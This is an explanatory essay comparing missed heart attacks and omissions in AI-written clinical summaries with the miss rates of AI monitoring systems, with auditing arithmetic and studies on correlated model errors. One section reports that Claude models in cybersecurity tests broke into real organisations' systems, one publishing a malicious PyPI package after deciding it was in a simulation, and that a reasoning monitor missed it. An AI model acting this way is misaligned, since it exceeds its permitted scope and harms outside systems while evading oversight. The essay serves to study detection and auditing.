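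People may be more consistent in catching different kinds of error. Fox and colleagues mention a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Still, when Bedi's team gave clinicians a summary and its source and asked them to look for important missing facts, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions that an AI model had identified.

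### How often it happens

The largest count comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Fifty doctors compared 450 GPT-4 notes with the transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They found that GPT-4 had left out 1,712 relevant sentences (3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts) and invented the content of 191 (1.47 percent of those in the notes). The percentages understate the gap because their denominators differ. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions, a ratio of nine to one.

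The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that standard, 17 percent of omissions and 44 percent of inventions were major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to lead to harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions. These totals combine 18 experiments, including some with prompts that worked badly, so they don't measure how often any one product fails.

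Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 condense doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits from about 800 words to 235. Forty-seven of the summaries left out something relevant, most often a finding from the physical examination. A senior physician rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the omissions averaged 0.67.

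That average is a poor measure of rare but serious omissions. Two omissions scored 4, meaning they could have caused permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and the other left out the patient's eye pressure. Two in 100 is a small count, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 7 percent, and it depends on one physician's ratings. Another summary left out a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose. That omission must have scored below 4, perhaps because staff had already ruled out an overdose.

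GPT-4 summarised these patients' notes after they had all gone home, so an omission of this kind could mislead the next doctor but could not have caused the decision to discharge them. Few researchers study the consequences of such summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

Newer models still leave out meaningful information. Lin's team used their salience model to pick out ten possible omissions in each of 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians, working separately, both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and an average of 2.8 per summary. The clinicians may have been too ready to agree, because the researchers included no decoys. They were also judging whether the omissions were meaningful, which is a lower bar than whether they were dangerous.

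In the audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of 565 notes, most of which were captured in August 2026. This rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. The researchers told two AI reviewers to reject any suspected error they could defensibly refute. When the researchers used a more lenient instruction on a sample of the notes, the share of suspected errors the reviewers kept rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A physician examined nine rejected errors that the reviewers had rated important and thought all nine were genuine. The true omission rate is therefore probably higher than 15.4 percent.

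### Doctors leave things out too

A fair test compares AI summaries with the ones doctors write. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) does this for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians reviewed both versions without knowing which was which, and liked them about equally. The AI summaries had twice as many omissions, but each set had five omissions that the reviewers thought could cause permanent harm. With so few serious omissions, their true rates could still differ considerably.

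*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward records for patients with acute poisoning, found a similar gap with newer models. The models and the physicians invented facts at about the same rate.

| Omissions | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, average per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries, potential for permanent harm, per 100 summaries | 5 | 5 |
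| Poisoning records, GPT-5.1, average per record | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Poisoning records, DeepSeek-V3.2, average per record | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Mock consultations, GPT-4 with Asgari's best prompt for omissions, average per note | 2.2 | 4 |

The last row favours AI, but the figure for doctors comes from an earlier study with different reviewers. The emergency physicians in Golchini's study also rated GPT-4o's one-sentence histories 3.69 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.25 for those written by physicians. But a physician's sentence opened a longer note, so the physician could leave details for later. The reviewers also judged both versions only against the old notes that GPT-4o had access to, although the physician had met the patient.

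Doctors' notes are a poor gold standard. Fox's team used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with transcripts of the consultations, and found material discrepancies in every note. In the larger collection, the most common discrepancy was a missing fact.

Even if doctors and models omitted the same number of facts, the consequences could differ. A doctor who writes a summary has usually examined the patient and may act on a fact without writing it down, while a doctor who relies on an AI summary may never learn that fact. Kahl and colleagues expect similar results at other hospitals because the tool they tested uses one standard prompt everywhere.

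### Remedies

Detailed instructions have produced the largest measured improvement. Asgari's team had GPT-4 fill in a fixed set of fields and write "not mentioned" where the transcript gave no information, but 25 notes still had 61 major omissions. Over several rounds, the researchers added rules such as including all important negative findings and always recording whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell to zero and minor ones from 130 to 54. But finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a rate of up to 11 percent of notes having one, and the researchers seem to have refined the prompt on the same consultations they used to test it.

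Having GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note also increased errors. Compared with a structured prompt without this step, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major fabrications from 4 to 25. A fact left off the list probably had little chance of reaching the note.

Listing facts seems to work better as a check on a finished note. Fox and colleagues had a model list what the transcript established and then look for each item in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the notes without one. This is better than guessing, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

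Lin's detector takes under 20 seconds and costs no more than 13 cents per summary. But it learned what is important from doctors' summaries, so it may overlook what they overlook, just as an ECG model trained on doctors' readings would repeat their misses. If doctors tended to leave out remarks like the wife's in line 8, the detector would learn to ignore them too.

Bedi's software highlights sentences in the record that seem important but missing from the summary. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, the clinicians caught 50.4 percent of omissions without the highlighting. With it, they caught 60.3 percent themselves, an increase that could be due to chance, while they and the software together caught 79.0 percent. The reviews took no longer with the highlighting. In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the highlighting, so it is unclear whether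 the highlighting improved the summaries.

The software's target is to leave no more than 15 percent of omissions unflagged on average. To meet it on long records, the software highlighted 62 to 72 percent of all sentences, so many that a doctor might as well read the whole record. The target also counts every omission equally, so if the software flags nine of ten important facts left out of a summary, it has missed only 10 percent, even if the tenth was the sign of a heart attack.

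Linking each statement in a summary to its source should help readers catch invented claims and softened facts. It helps much less with omissions, because a fact that was left out has no statement to link from.

The most reliable way to preserve a fact may be to show it to staff without passing it through the model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes hospitals in Taiwan where a model sometimes produced an average temperature that wasn't in the record. The developers stopped using it to extract vital signs, and nurses now see the recorded measurements directly. Hospitals could do the same with a short list of red flags, but someone has to choose the right ones. In the constructed example, a field for "time pain began" might have been filled with 10 pm from line 1, while one for "time current pain began" would have been more likely to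 preserve line 8.

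## Whether missed cases come to light afterwards

A wrong diagnosis can stay hidden once the patient has gone home, just as nothing prompts a reader to look for a fact that a summary leaves out. An emergency department has to find out about its misses before it can measure its miss rate and work to lower it.

Missed heart attacks are easier to discover than most errors. Many patients return within days, as those in Polevoi's study did. A later blood test can reveal the damage in others, so Pope's team asked patients to come back for one. Look-back studies, which depend on patients returning, give a miss rate not far below the one Pope found by following up every patient, so most missed heart attacks are probably discovered.

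Other errors hardly ever come to light. Newman-Toker and colleagues describe a trial in patients whose dizziness came from a harmless inner-ear disorder. Emergency staff correctly diagnosed 9 of 68, while specialists correctly diagnosed 50 of 68. More than a million people a year probably visit US emergency departments with these disorders, yet the disorders appear on none of the lists of common errors compiled from malpractice claims and incident reports. Most of these patients presumably get better or put up with the dizziness, and the emergency doctor never learns of the error.

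### Two counts at the same hospitals

Lisa Calder, a physician in Ottawa, led two studies of harm at the same two emergency departments, using different methods. *Adverse events among patients registered in high-acuity areas of the emergency department* (Calder, Forster and colleagues, 2010) covered 503 patients and is the basis for the disputed estimate of 250,000 US deaths. A research nurse telephoned patients about two weeks after they went home, and a medical student reviewed the charts of those who had stayed in hospital. Physicians then judged whether medical care had contributed to anything that had gone wrong. They found that a diagnostic problem had harmed ten patients, or 2.0 percent.

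The later study covered 13,495 visits. The researchers relied mainly on hospital records to find people who had come back within seven days, and did not contact patients. According to Newman-Toker and colleagues, this method found diagnostic harm in 0.11 percent of visits, one-eighteenth of the rate in the telephone study. The death rates differed 27-fold, but each study recorded only one death, so that comparison means little.

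The details of the telephone study suggest that a search for returning patients overlooks fewer than 17 of every 18 harms. Of the 21 discharged patients who suffered harm of any kind, 16 had gone back to an emergency department or entered hospital, where a search of records could have found them. When Calder and colleagues left out what they had learned only from the telephone calls, the number of preventable harms among discharged patients stayed the same.

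The seven-day limit probably matters more, because only about half of the harm to discharged patients appeared within a week. Three of the ten diagnostic problems were in admitted patients, and a search for return visits would rarely find those. That leaves seven discharged patients, or 1.4 percent of the 503. If half of them came to harm within a week and three-quarters of those returned to a hospital, a search like the later one would have found about 0.5 percent. The narrower search therefore explains a factor of about four in the difference. The remaining factor of about five must come from chance, stricter reviewing or differences between the patients, who in the telephone study came only from the areas reserved for the sickest.

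The professional bodies that objected to the 2022 review also criticised its use of this study. Their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (ACEP, 2022) points out that fully qualified physicians first assessed fewer than half of the patients, while residents and medical students saw the rest. This is a reason not to apply the 2.0 percent to every emergency department, but it doesn't explain the gap between two studies at the same teaching hospitals.

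Checking for patients who return is still a good way to find errors to learn from. EMOttawa Blog's *ED Return Visits* (2026) reports that when Calder's team looked at patients who came back within 72 hours and needed admission, about one in eight had suffered harm related to the original visit. Voluntary reports from staff were little use for finding such errors. The blog also warns against judging doctors by their raw rate of return visits, which includes returns for unrelated complaints.

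### The patients who never return

*Unscheduled returns to the emergency department* (Nuñez, Hexdall and Aguirre-Jaime, 2006) compared 250 patients in Tenerife who made an unplanned return within 72 hours with 250 who did not. Newman-Toker and colleagues explain that each comparison patient was the next one the department had seen after a patient who later returned. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20 percent of those who returned and 4 percent of those who didn't.

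But the hospital had sent home 32,523 eligible patients, and only 250 of them returned. If the comparison group was typical, the errors divide up like this:

returned: 0.20 × 250 = 50

did not return: 0.04 × 32,273 ≈ 1,291

About 96 percent of the errors (1,291 of 1,341) involved patients who never came back, so a hospital that reviewed only return visits would have missed them.

The 96 percent figure depends on only ten errors in the comparison group, but it is more reliable than that suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for ten in 250 runs from 1.9 to 7.2 percent, which would put between 93 and 98 percent of errors in patients who did not return. One objection, made in the joint letter, is that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011, so its doctors may have made more mistakes than American ones. That could raise the error rate in both groups without changing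 each group's share of the errors. Returning patients would account for half of the errors only if their error rate were 129 times as high as that of other patients. In Tenerife it was five times as high.

A more serious limitation is that an "error" here meant a discrepancy between the initial and final diagnosis, which may have done no harm. Someone with a missed heart attack is also much more likely to seek help again than someone with a mislabelled stomach ache. The 96 percent shouldn't be applied to heart attacks, for which look-back studies and active follow-up give much closer results.

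Even when patients seek help again, the doctor who made the mistake may not find out. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite a finding that 37 percent of patients with a diagnostic error went to a different hospital the next time, compared with 25 percent of returning patients in general. They also report that when researchers switched from searching old records of injured patients to checking new patients as they came in, the share of fractures found to have been missed rose from 2 to 9 percent.

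This affects how much weight to give doctors' own impressions. In ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the patient safety expert Jeremiah Schuur argues that the 2022 review's figures would mean one missed diagnosis per shift. He had overseen meetings at several hospitals where staff discuss deaths and complications, and had seen far fewer. But those meetings cover only errors that someone has discovered, so they can't refute an estimate of undiscovered ones. Hardeep Singh, who has studied diagnostic error since 2005, makes a better objection. He agrees that these errors are a significant problem, but thinks the review's extrapolations from weak data damage trust. The Tenerife result is a strong reason to follow up patients who don't return, though it is a weak basis for estimating a national total.

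### Blocked arteries that the final diagnosis hides

Doctors can admit a patient, diagnose his heart attack and still not realise that they overlooked something. This can happen when an artery is blocked but the ECG doesn't show enough ST elevation to call for reopening the artery at once.

*Missing occlusions* (2023) reviewed 382 patients whom two academic emergency departments had admitted with suspected acute coronary syndrome. A blocked artery had caused a heart attack in 141 of them, and 84 of the 141 (59.6 percent) were not admitted under the urgent ST-elevation category. Because all 84 were admitted, none was a missed case in the usual sense. But their median time from arrival to an examination of the coronary arteries was 1,712 minutes, or more than 28 hours, compared with 103 minutes for patients in the urgent category.

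A hospital that compared admission and discharge diagnoses would find its false alarms, but not the blocked arteries it had missed in patients without ST elevation. If doctors rush a patient to the catheter laboratory and find no blockage, they change the diagnosis, which records the false alarm. This happened to 13.9 percent of the patients in the urgent category. But if they find a blocked artery a day late in a patient without ST elevation, the official diagnosis is still a heart attack without ST elevation. Nearly a third of the patients in the less urgent category had a blocked artery, and they all left with the diagnosis they came in with.

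The final diagnosis may even depend on how quickly doctors acted. *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation* found that treatment within two hours predicted an ST-elevation diagnosis better than ST elevation on the ECG did. Hospital quality measures use these diagnoses, so a measure of how fast a hospital treats ST-elevation heart attacks could leave out some of the patients it treated most slowly.

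Some cardiologists and emergency physicians want to classify heart attacks by whether the artery is blocked. According to *OMI/NOMI*, which argues for this change, only 43 percent of heart attacks with a blocked artery meet the ST-elevation rule. *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion* gives a range of 44 to 72 percent. The reformers also argue that, among patients without ST elevation, those with a blocked artery and delayed treatment are almost twice as likely to die as those without a blocked artery. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because a blocked artery is more dangerous to begin with. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* links delay itself to higher mortality, but sicker or more complicated patients may also wait longer.

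In *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki (2026) explain that the existing categories have lasted because they are simple, hospitals everywhere use them, and they are tied to procedures for treating patients quickly. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a heart attack from a blocked artery, and a looser rule could produce more false alarms. False alarms are already common. At the hospital studied in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, 118 of 304 emergency calls to the team that reopens arteries (38.8 percent) were false alarms. Mashiah and colleagues would keep the old category and add the new one to it.

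The lack of an agreed definition is a difficulty. *Missing occlusions* counted patients whose arteries were open by the time doctors looked as having had an occlusion if their troponin later peaked at a very high level. Such a peak is a reasonable sign that a clot had blocked the artery and then dissolved, but no doctor could have known the peak when reading the first ECG. Doctors may therefore have had little reason to hurry with some of the 84 patients.

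The current US guideline keeps the existing categories, according to the American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2025). It allows urgent treatment of high-risk patients without ST elevation, but its criteria for doing so identified few of the blocked arteries in the Turkish trial DIFOCCULT-3. The trial is also testing whether the new approach limits damage to the heart, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI* lists it as active but no longer recruiting. Before the result is known, hospitals could record how many patients in the less urgent category turn out to have a blocked artery and how long those patients waited, without changing anyone's treatment.

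### How Anthropic found four intrusions

When an AI system wrongly dismisses an alert or a report, there may be no returning patient to reveal the mistake, so someone has to search for it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that such a search can happen late and miss a lot.

Four Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

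Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the first three incidents came to light. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began to review its records two days later, and within a day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about them, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident, the three might have stayed hidden for much longer.

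The first search also missed an intrusion from January. Anthropic discovered it seven months later, in August, when it was collecting records for the independent evaluator METR and came across test runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

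That result is only moderately reassuring. A search that caught half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search. Claude may also overlook some of the same problems as the Claude models whose records it was reviewing.

The models preferred the harmless reading that everything they met was part of a simulation. In the clearest case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. When it met the site's defences against bots, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next step it had decided that it was probably in a simulation. It then published the package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and mistook the security scanners that installed it for scripted characters in the exercise.

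Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from this run to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly said so in about 1 percent of its steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fresh copies saw each piece without its original context, which had included the statement that there was no internet access. Someone who has been told that an exercise is simulated should discount realistic details, and in most such tests the harmless reading would have been correct.

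In a further experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with added evidence that the system was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of replays. It gave up the planned upload only when it received an explicit message that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

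Anthropic's first explanation was also milder than its later one. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In July, Anthropic had also found it reassuring that an internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

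Anthropic tested whether new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. The software missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it relied on the same false explanation in the model's reasoning, that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it. Whoever checks a dismissed case should therefore look at the evidence before reading the system's reasons for dismissing it. McCarthy's reviewers reread the ECGs blinded for a similar reason.

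### Auditing the dismissed cases

The nearest equivalent to calling patients back is to take a random sample of the cases an AI system has dismissed and investigate each one properly. Suppose a system reads 100,000 security alerts in a month, passes 5,000 to staff and dismisses the other 95,000. Staff investigate the alerts they receive and find that 485 are serious. If the system has wrongly dismissed another 15 serious alerts, its miss rate is 15 out of 500, or 3 percent.

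If staff check a randomly chosen share f of the dismissed alerts, the chance that they find none of the 15 is

(1 − f)¹⁵

To bring this down to 5 percent, they have to check 18 percent of the dismissed alerts, or about 17,200. If they find nothing serious, they can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 3 percent. This calculation uses the 3/n rule, corrected for checking a large part of the total. At ten minutes per alert, the audit would take nearly 2,900 hours.

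| Miss rate to rule out | Serious alerts among the 95,000 dismissed | Alerts to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 17,200 |
| 10% | 54 | 5,100 |
| 20% | 121 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 485 | 590 |

So a company can find out that its system is very bad with fairly little checking, though showing that it is as good as an emergency department is with heart attacks takes much more. A company that checked 590 dismissed alerts a month would almost certainly notice if its system was missing half of the serious ones.

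If an audit does find misses, the company can also use it to estimate how many there are. If staff check 2,300 alerts and find three serious ones, the best estimate for all 95,000 is 3 × 95,000 ÷ 2,300, or about 124. The system passed on another 485 serious alerts, so it missed about 124 out of 609, or 20 percent. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 43 percent, but it is enough to show that the company has a problem.

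Random checks work badly when the danger is very rare. If there were 50 serious alerts and the system dismissed two of them, staff would have to check 78 percent of its dismissals to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, so the system would save them little work.

They can save effort by checking mainly the dismissed alerts that the system rated most worrying. If 12 of the 15 misses were among the top 9,500, checking 2,100 of those would probably find one. But this overlooks errors outside that group, as does reviewing only the patients who return. In Tenerife, those patients had five times the usual error rate but accounted for only 4 percent of the errors. An AI system may also be confident when it is wrong, as ChatGPT Health was, so some checks should be purely random.

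These sample sizes are based on the assumption that checkers recognise every serious alert they see. If they recognise only half, they have to check twice as many alerts. Some misses will not be recognisable from the stored record, so staff may need to contact the owner of an affected system, who may not have noticed anything wrong.

A cheaper method is to plant alerts that staff know to be serious and count how many the system dismisses. A few hundred would give a fairly precise miss rate, however rare real attacks are, but only for the kinds of danger that someone thought to plant. For example, Anthropic tested its models extensively before release, but it had never given them an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within its limits.

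## Where the comparison between patients and AI signals fails

An audit can show how many serious cases an AI system misses, but its operators still have to decide what miss rate to expect. The 3 percent figure for heart attacks is a poor guide, because heart attacks are common among people with chest pain and usually show up in a blood test. Many of the dangers AI systems look for are far rarer and have no such test, and some come from people trying to avoid detection. But AI systems have some advantages over doctors.

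### One serious case in 100,000

About one in ten people with chest pain is having a heart attack. Suppose instead that one case in 100,000 is serious, and that a detector separates serious cases from harmless ones as well as in the chest pain example, where the means of the two bell curves were 2.5 standard deviations apart. A million cases would then include ten serious ones. To miss only 3 percent of serious cases, the detector would have to flag about 270,000 harmless ones, or nearly 28,000 for each serious case it caught. If staff could tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless cases, the detector would miss about 72 percent of the serious ones.

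The rule for deciding when a work-up is worth doing also applies here. The last column of the table shows, for each threshold, how many needless investigations someone using it would have to accept in exchange for catching one serious case.

| Serious cases missed | False alarms per million cases | Needless investigations one catch must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 270,000 | 480,000 |
| 20% | 49,000 | 36,000 |
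| 50% | 6,200 | 4,400 |
| 72% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 94% | 30 | 99 |

In the chest pain example, a 3 percent miss rate makes sense if catching a heart attack is worth about 44 needless work-ups. For AI signals, the same miss rate makes sense only if catching a serious case is worth about 480,000 needless investigations. A company that valued a catch at 99 needless investigations, as a doctor with a 1 percent threshold does, should accept missing 94 percent of serious cases. The 3 percent rate therefore doesn't transfer to AI signals, even with an equally good detector. To miss only 3 percent of serious cases while raising one false alarm per 1,000 harmless ones, a detector would need mean scores for the two groups about 5 standard deviations apart, twice the original distance.

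Real dangers can be nearly this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that one in 2,000 messages to ChatGPT contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and one in 10,000 shows possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. A footnote compares detecting such messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs were involved in the intrusions, or about one in 23,500.

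A monitor can therefore do well in a test and still be almost unusable in practice. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions by AI systems, counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75 percent of bad cases and at least 70 percent of its alarms are correct. The test assumes that 8 percent of cases are bad, a figure based on the rate of malicious user requests. A monitor that barely met both standards would flag about 2.8 percent of harmless cases. If only one case in 100,000 were bad, it would raise about 3,700 false alarms for each correct one.

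Rarity also limits what a company can learn before it releases a model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour too unlikely to appear in testing will occur in public use. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a million. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

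However, the calculation makes the task look harder than it often is. Heart attacks are also very rare in the whole population. At 200 a year per 100,000 people, about one person in 180,000 has a heart attack on a given day. Emergency departments see a much higher share because most people without symptoms stay at home. Software can do a similar first sort, since most messages to a chatbot are about things like recipes or homework and look nothing like a threat. If a simple filter removed 99.9 percent of the harmless cases and kept all ten serious ones, about one in 100 of the remaining cases would be serious. But the harmless cases left would be those that look most like real danger, and any serious case the filter removed would be missed.

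False alarms can also use far fewer resources than in a hospital. A needless admission takes up a bed, whereas OpenAI can send a sensitive conversation to a safer model or show the user a crisis line. A company might reasonably accept 270,000 false alarms of that kind, but if a person had to spend ten minutes on each, the work would take 45,000 hours.

### Many copies, one mistake

A second check can catch what the first one missed, but only if it makes different errors. If two doctors each miss 3 percent of heart attacks and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same patient about once in 1,100 heart attacks. Copies of one model tend to share their errors. A hospital chain that used one model might therefore have an acceptable average miss rate and still wrongly send home the same kind of patient at every site.

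Physicians differ from one another more than language models do. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared 25 physicians and 12 language models on 50 clinical decisions. Pairs of physicians chose the same action in 38 to 82 percent of cases, and pairs of models in 60 to 92 percent. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues had four emergency physicians in China work through real chest pain records from a Boston hospital. Each physician misdiagnosed between 25.6 and 50 percent of the patients with a dangerous condition, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. The physicians read different cases, in translation, so not all of this spread reflects skill.

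In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across pairs of 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with a third if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

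Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt almost anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with Kim's study, repeated the analysis with an allowance for how hard each question was. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, it will treat the question as a hard one. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, it found hardly any shared error, although those models probably have a lot in common. The shared error reappeared as other companies' models were added.

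Two models may fail together because the case is hard or because they learned from similar data. The result for the patient is the same, but a human reader is more likely to help in the second situation. The evidence on how much human readers help is mixed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that five AI systems all gave the wrong main diagnosis in 8 of 150 primary care cases, and that every physician was also wrong in seven of those. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found more benefit from human readers in 2,133 written cases. When one of their five models left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. The models, which are now old, agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when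 the models were wrong.

Majority votes among models have had disappointing results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, partly because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, and probably also because weaker models had an equal vote. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, got a modest improvement by choosing models that write in different ways. Their groups of five gave about 10 percent fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

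Some figures exaggerate how much AI models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Models from different companies can also disagree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 gave different grades to the same medical answers, even when they used the same marking rules.

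*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that each hospital should measure how often its clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases before it adopts the model. In the paper's invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of cases, the model in 7.5 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 0.7 percent. But the model is right in 84 percent of the cases that clinicians get wrong, so a second reader can be valuable even when its errors overlap with the first reader's.

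The overlap can grow when clinicians and models work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 percent of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3 percent of the time when it answered first.

### Signals without a blood test

The troponin blood test is useful partly because its result doesn't depend on how the patient describes the symptoms. It can point to a heart problem even after a doctor has settled on acid reflux. A second AI model that rereads an ambiguous message has only the same words as evidence.

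Some AI signals can be checked independently, as when investigators compare a suspected break-in with network records. A user's state of mind is harder to verify. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT had responded acceptably in serious mental health conversations, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Unreliable labels cause larger errors when the danger is rare. If one case in 100,000 were serious and reviewers wrongly labelled one harmless case in 1,000 as serious, they would produce about 100 false positives for each real case. The base rate they reported would also be about 100 times too high.

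Later information can help, as a second troponin test does. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless alone but worrying after signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A model now writes short notes about such signs for ChatGPT to use later. In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged over several conversations, its measure of safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but neither score measures how often they left out an important sign.

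Even when a good test exists, a system can misuse it. Wu and colleagues also gave the chest pain records to ten language models with publicly available weights. The models had to request each examination, blood test or scan, and they misdiagnosed between 24.5 and 45.3 percent of the 139 patients with dangerous conditions. The hospital had admitted all of these patients, so none of their cases was a missed heart attack in the usual sense. For the heart attacks they misdiagnosed, the models typically obtained about one troponin result when three were available. They also treated a negative troponin as ruling out any heart problem, and some never ordered the scan that could have shown a clot in the lung or a torn aorta. The physician who sent Polevoi's patient home had also relied on a single normal troponin.

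Rare dangers and impractical tests are also a problem in medicine, for example with spinal abscesses. In *Diagnostic Delays Are Common, and Classic Presentations Are Rare*, Durant, Copos and colleagues (2025) studied 457 patients in northern California who had one. In the 30 days before diagnosis, 71 percent had visited a clinic or emergency department with symptoms that could have come from the abscess, though some of those visits may have been too early for anyone to find it. Only about 11 percent had the classic combination of back or neck pain, fever and weakness at diagnosis.

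An MRI scan can reveal an abscess, but Durant and colleagues consider it infeasible to scan everyone with back pain. In a study they cite of 1.3 million people sent home from emergency departments with non-specific back pain, about one in 1,000 had an abscess. If doctors could sort such patients as well as in the chest pain example, and hospitals could scan 1 percent of those without an abscess, they would still miss about 43 percent of the abscesses. For many AI signals, an abscess is a better comparison than a heart attack, and it suggests a miss rate far above 3 percent.

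### When the danger adapts

An attacker can make a harmful input look harmless and try again after each failure, whereas the symptoms of a spinal abscess don't adapt to a hospital's rules. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. A miss rate from ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how a system will cope with someone looking for its weak points. Errors shared between models add to the risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that inputs designed to fool one model can also fool others with a similar structure.

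Repeated attempts also help the defender if the system connects them. Twenty-two blocked requests from one account are a much stronger warning than any one of them. Many serious signals don't come from attackers, however. Someone who describes suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may be vague or ambivalent without trying to fool it, and in that respect is more like a patient.

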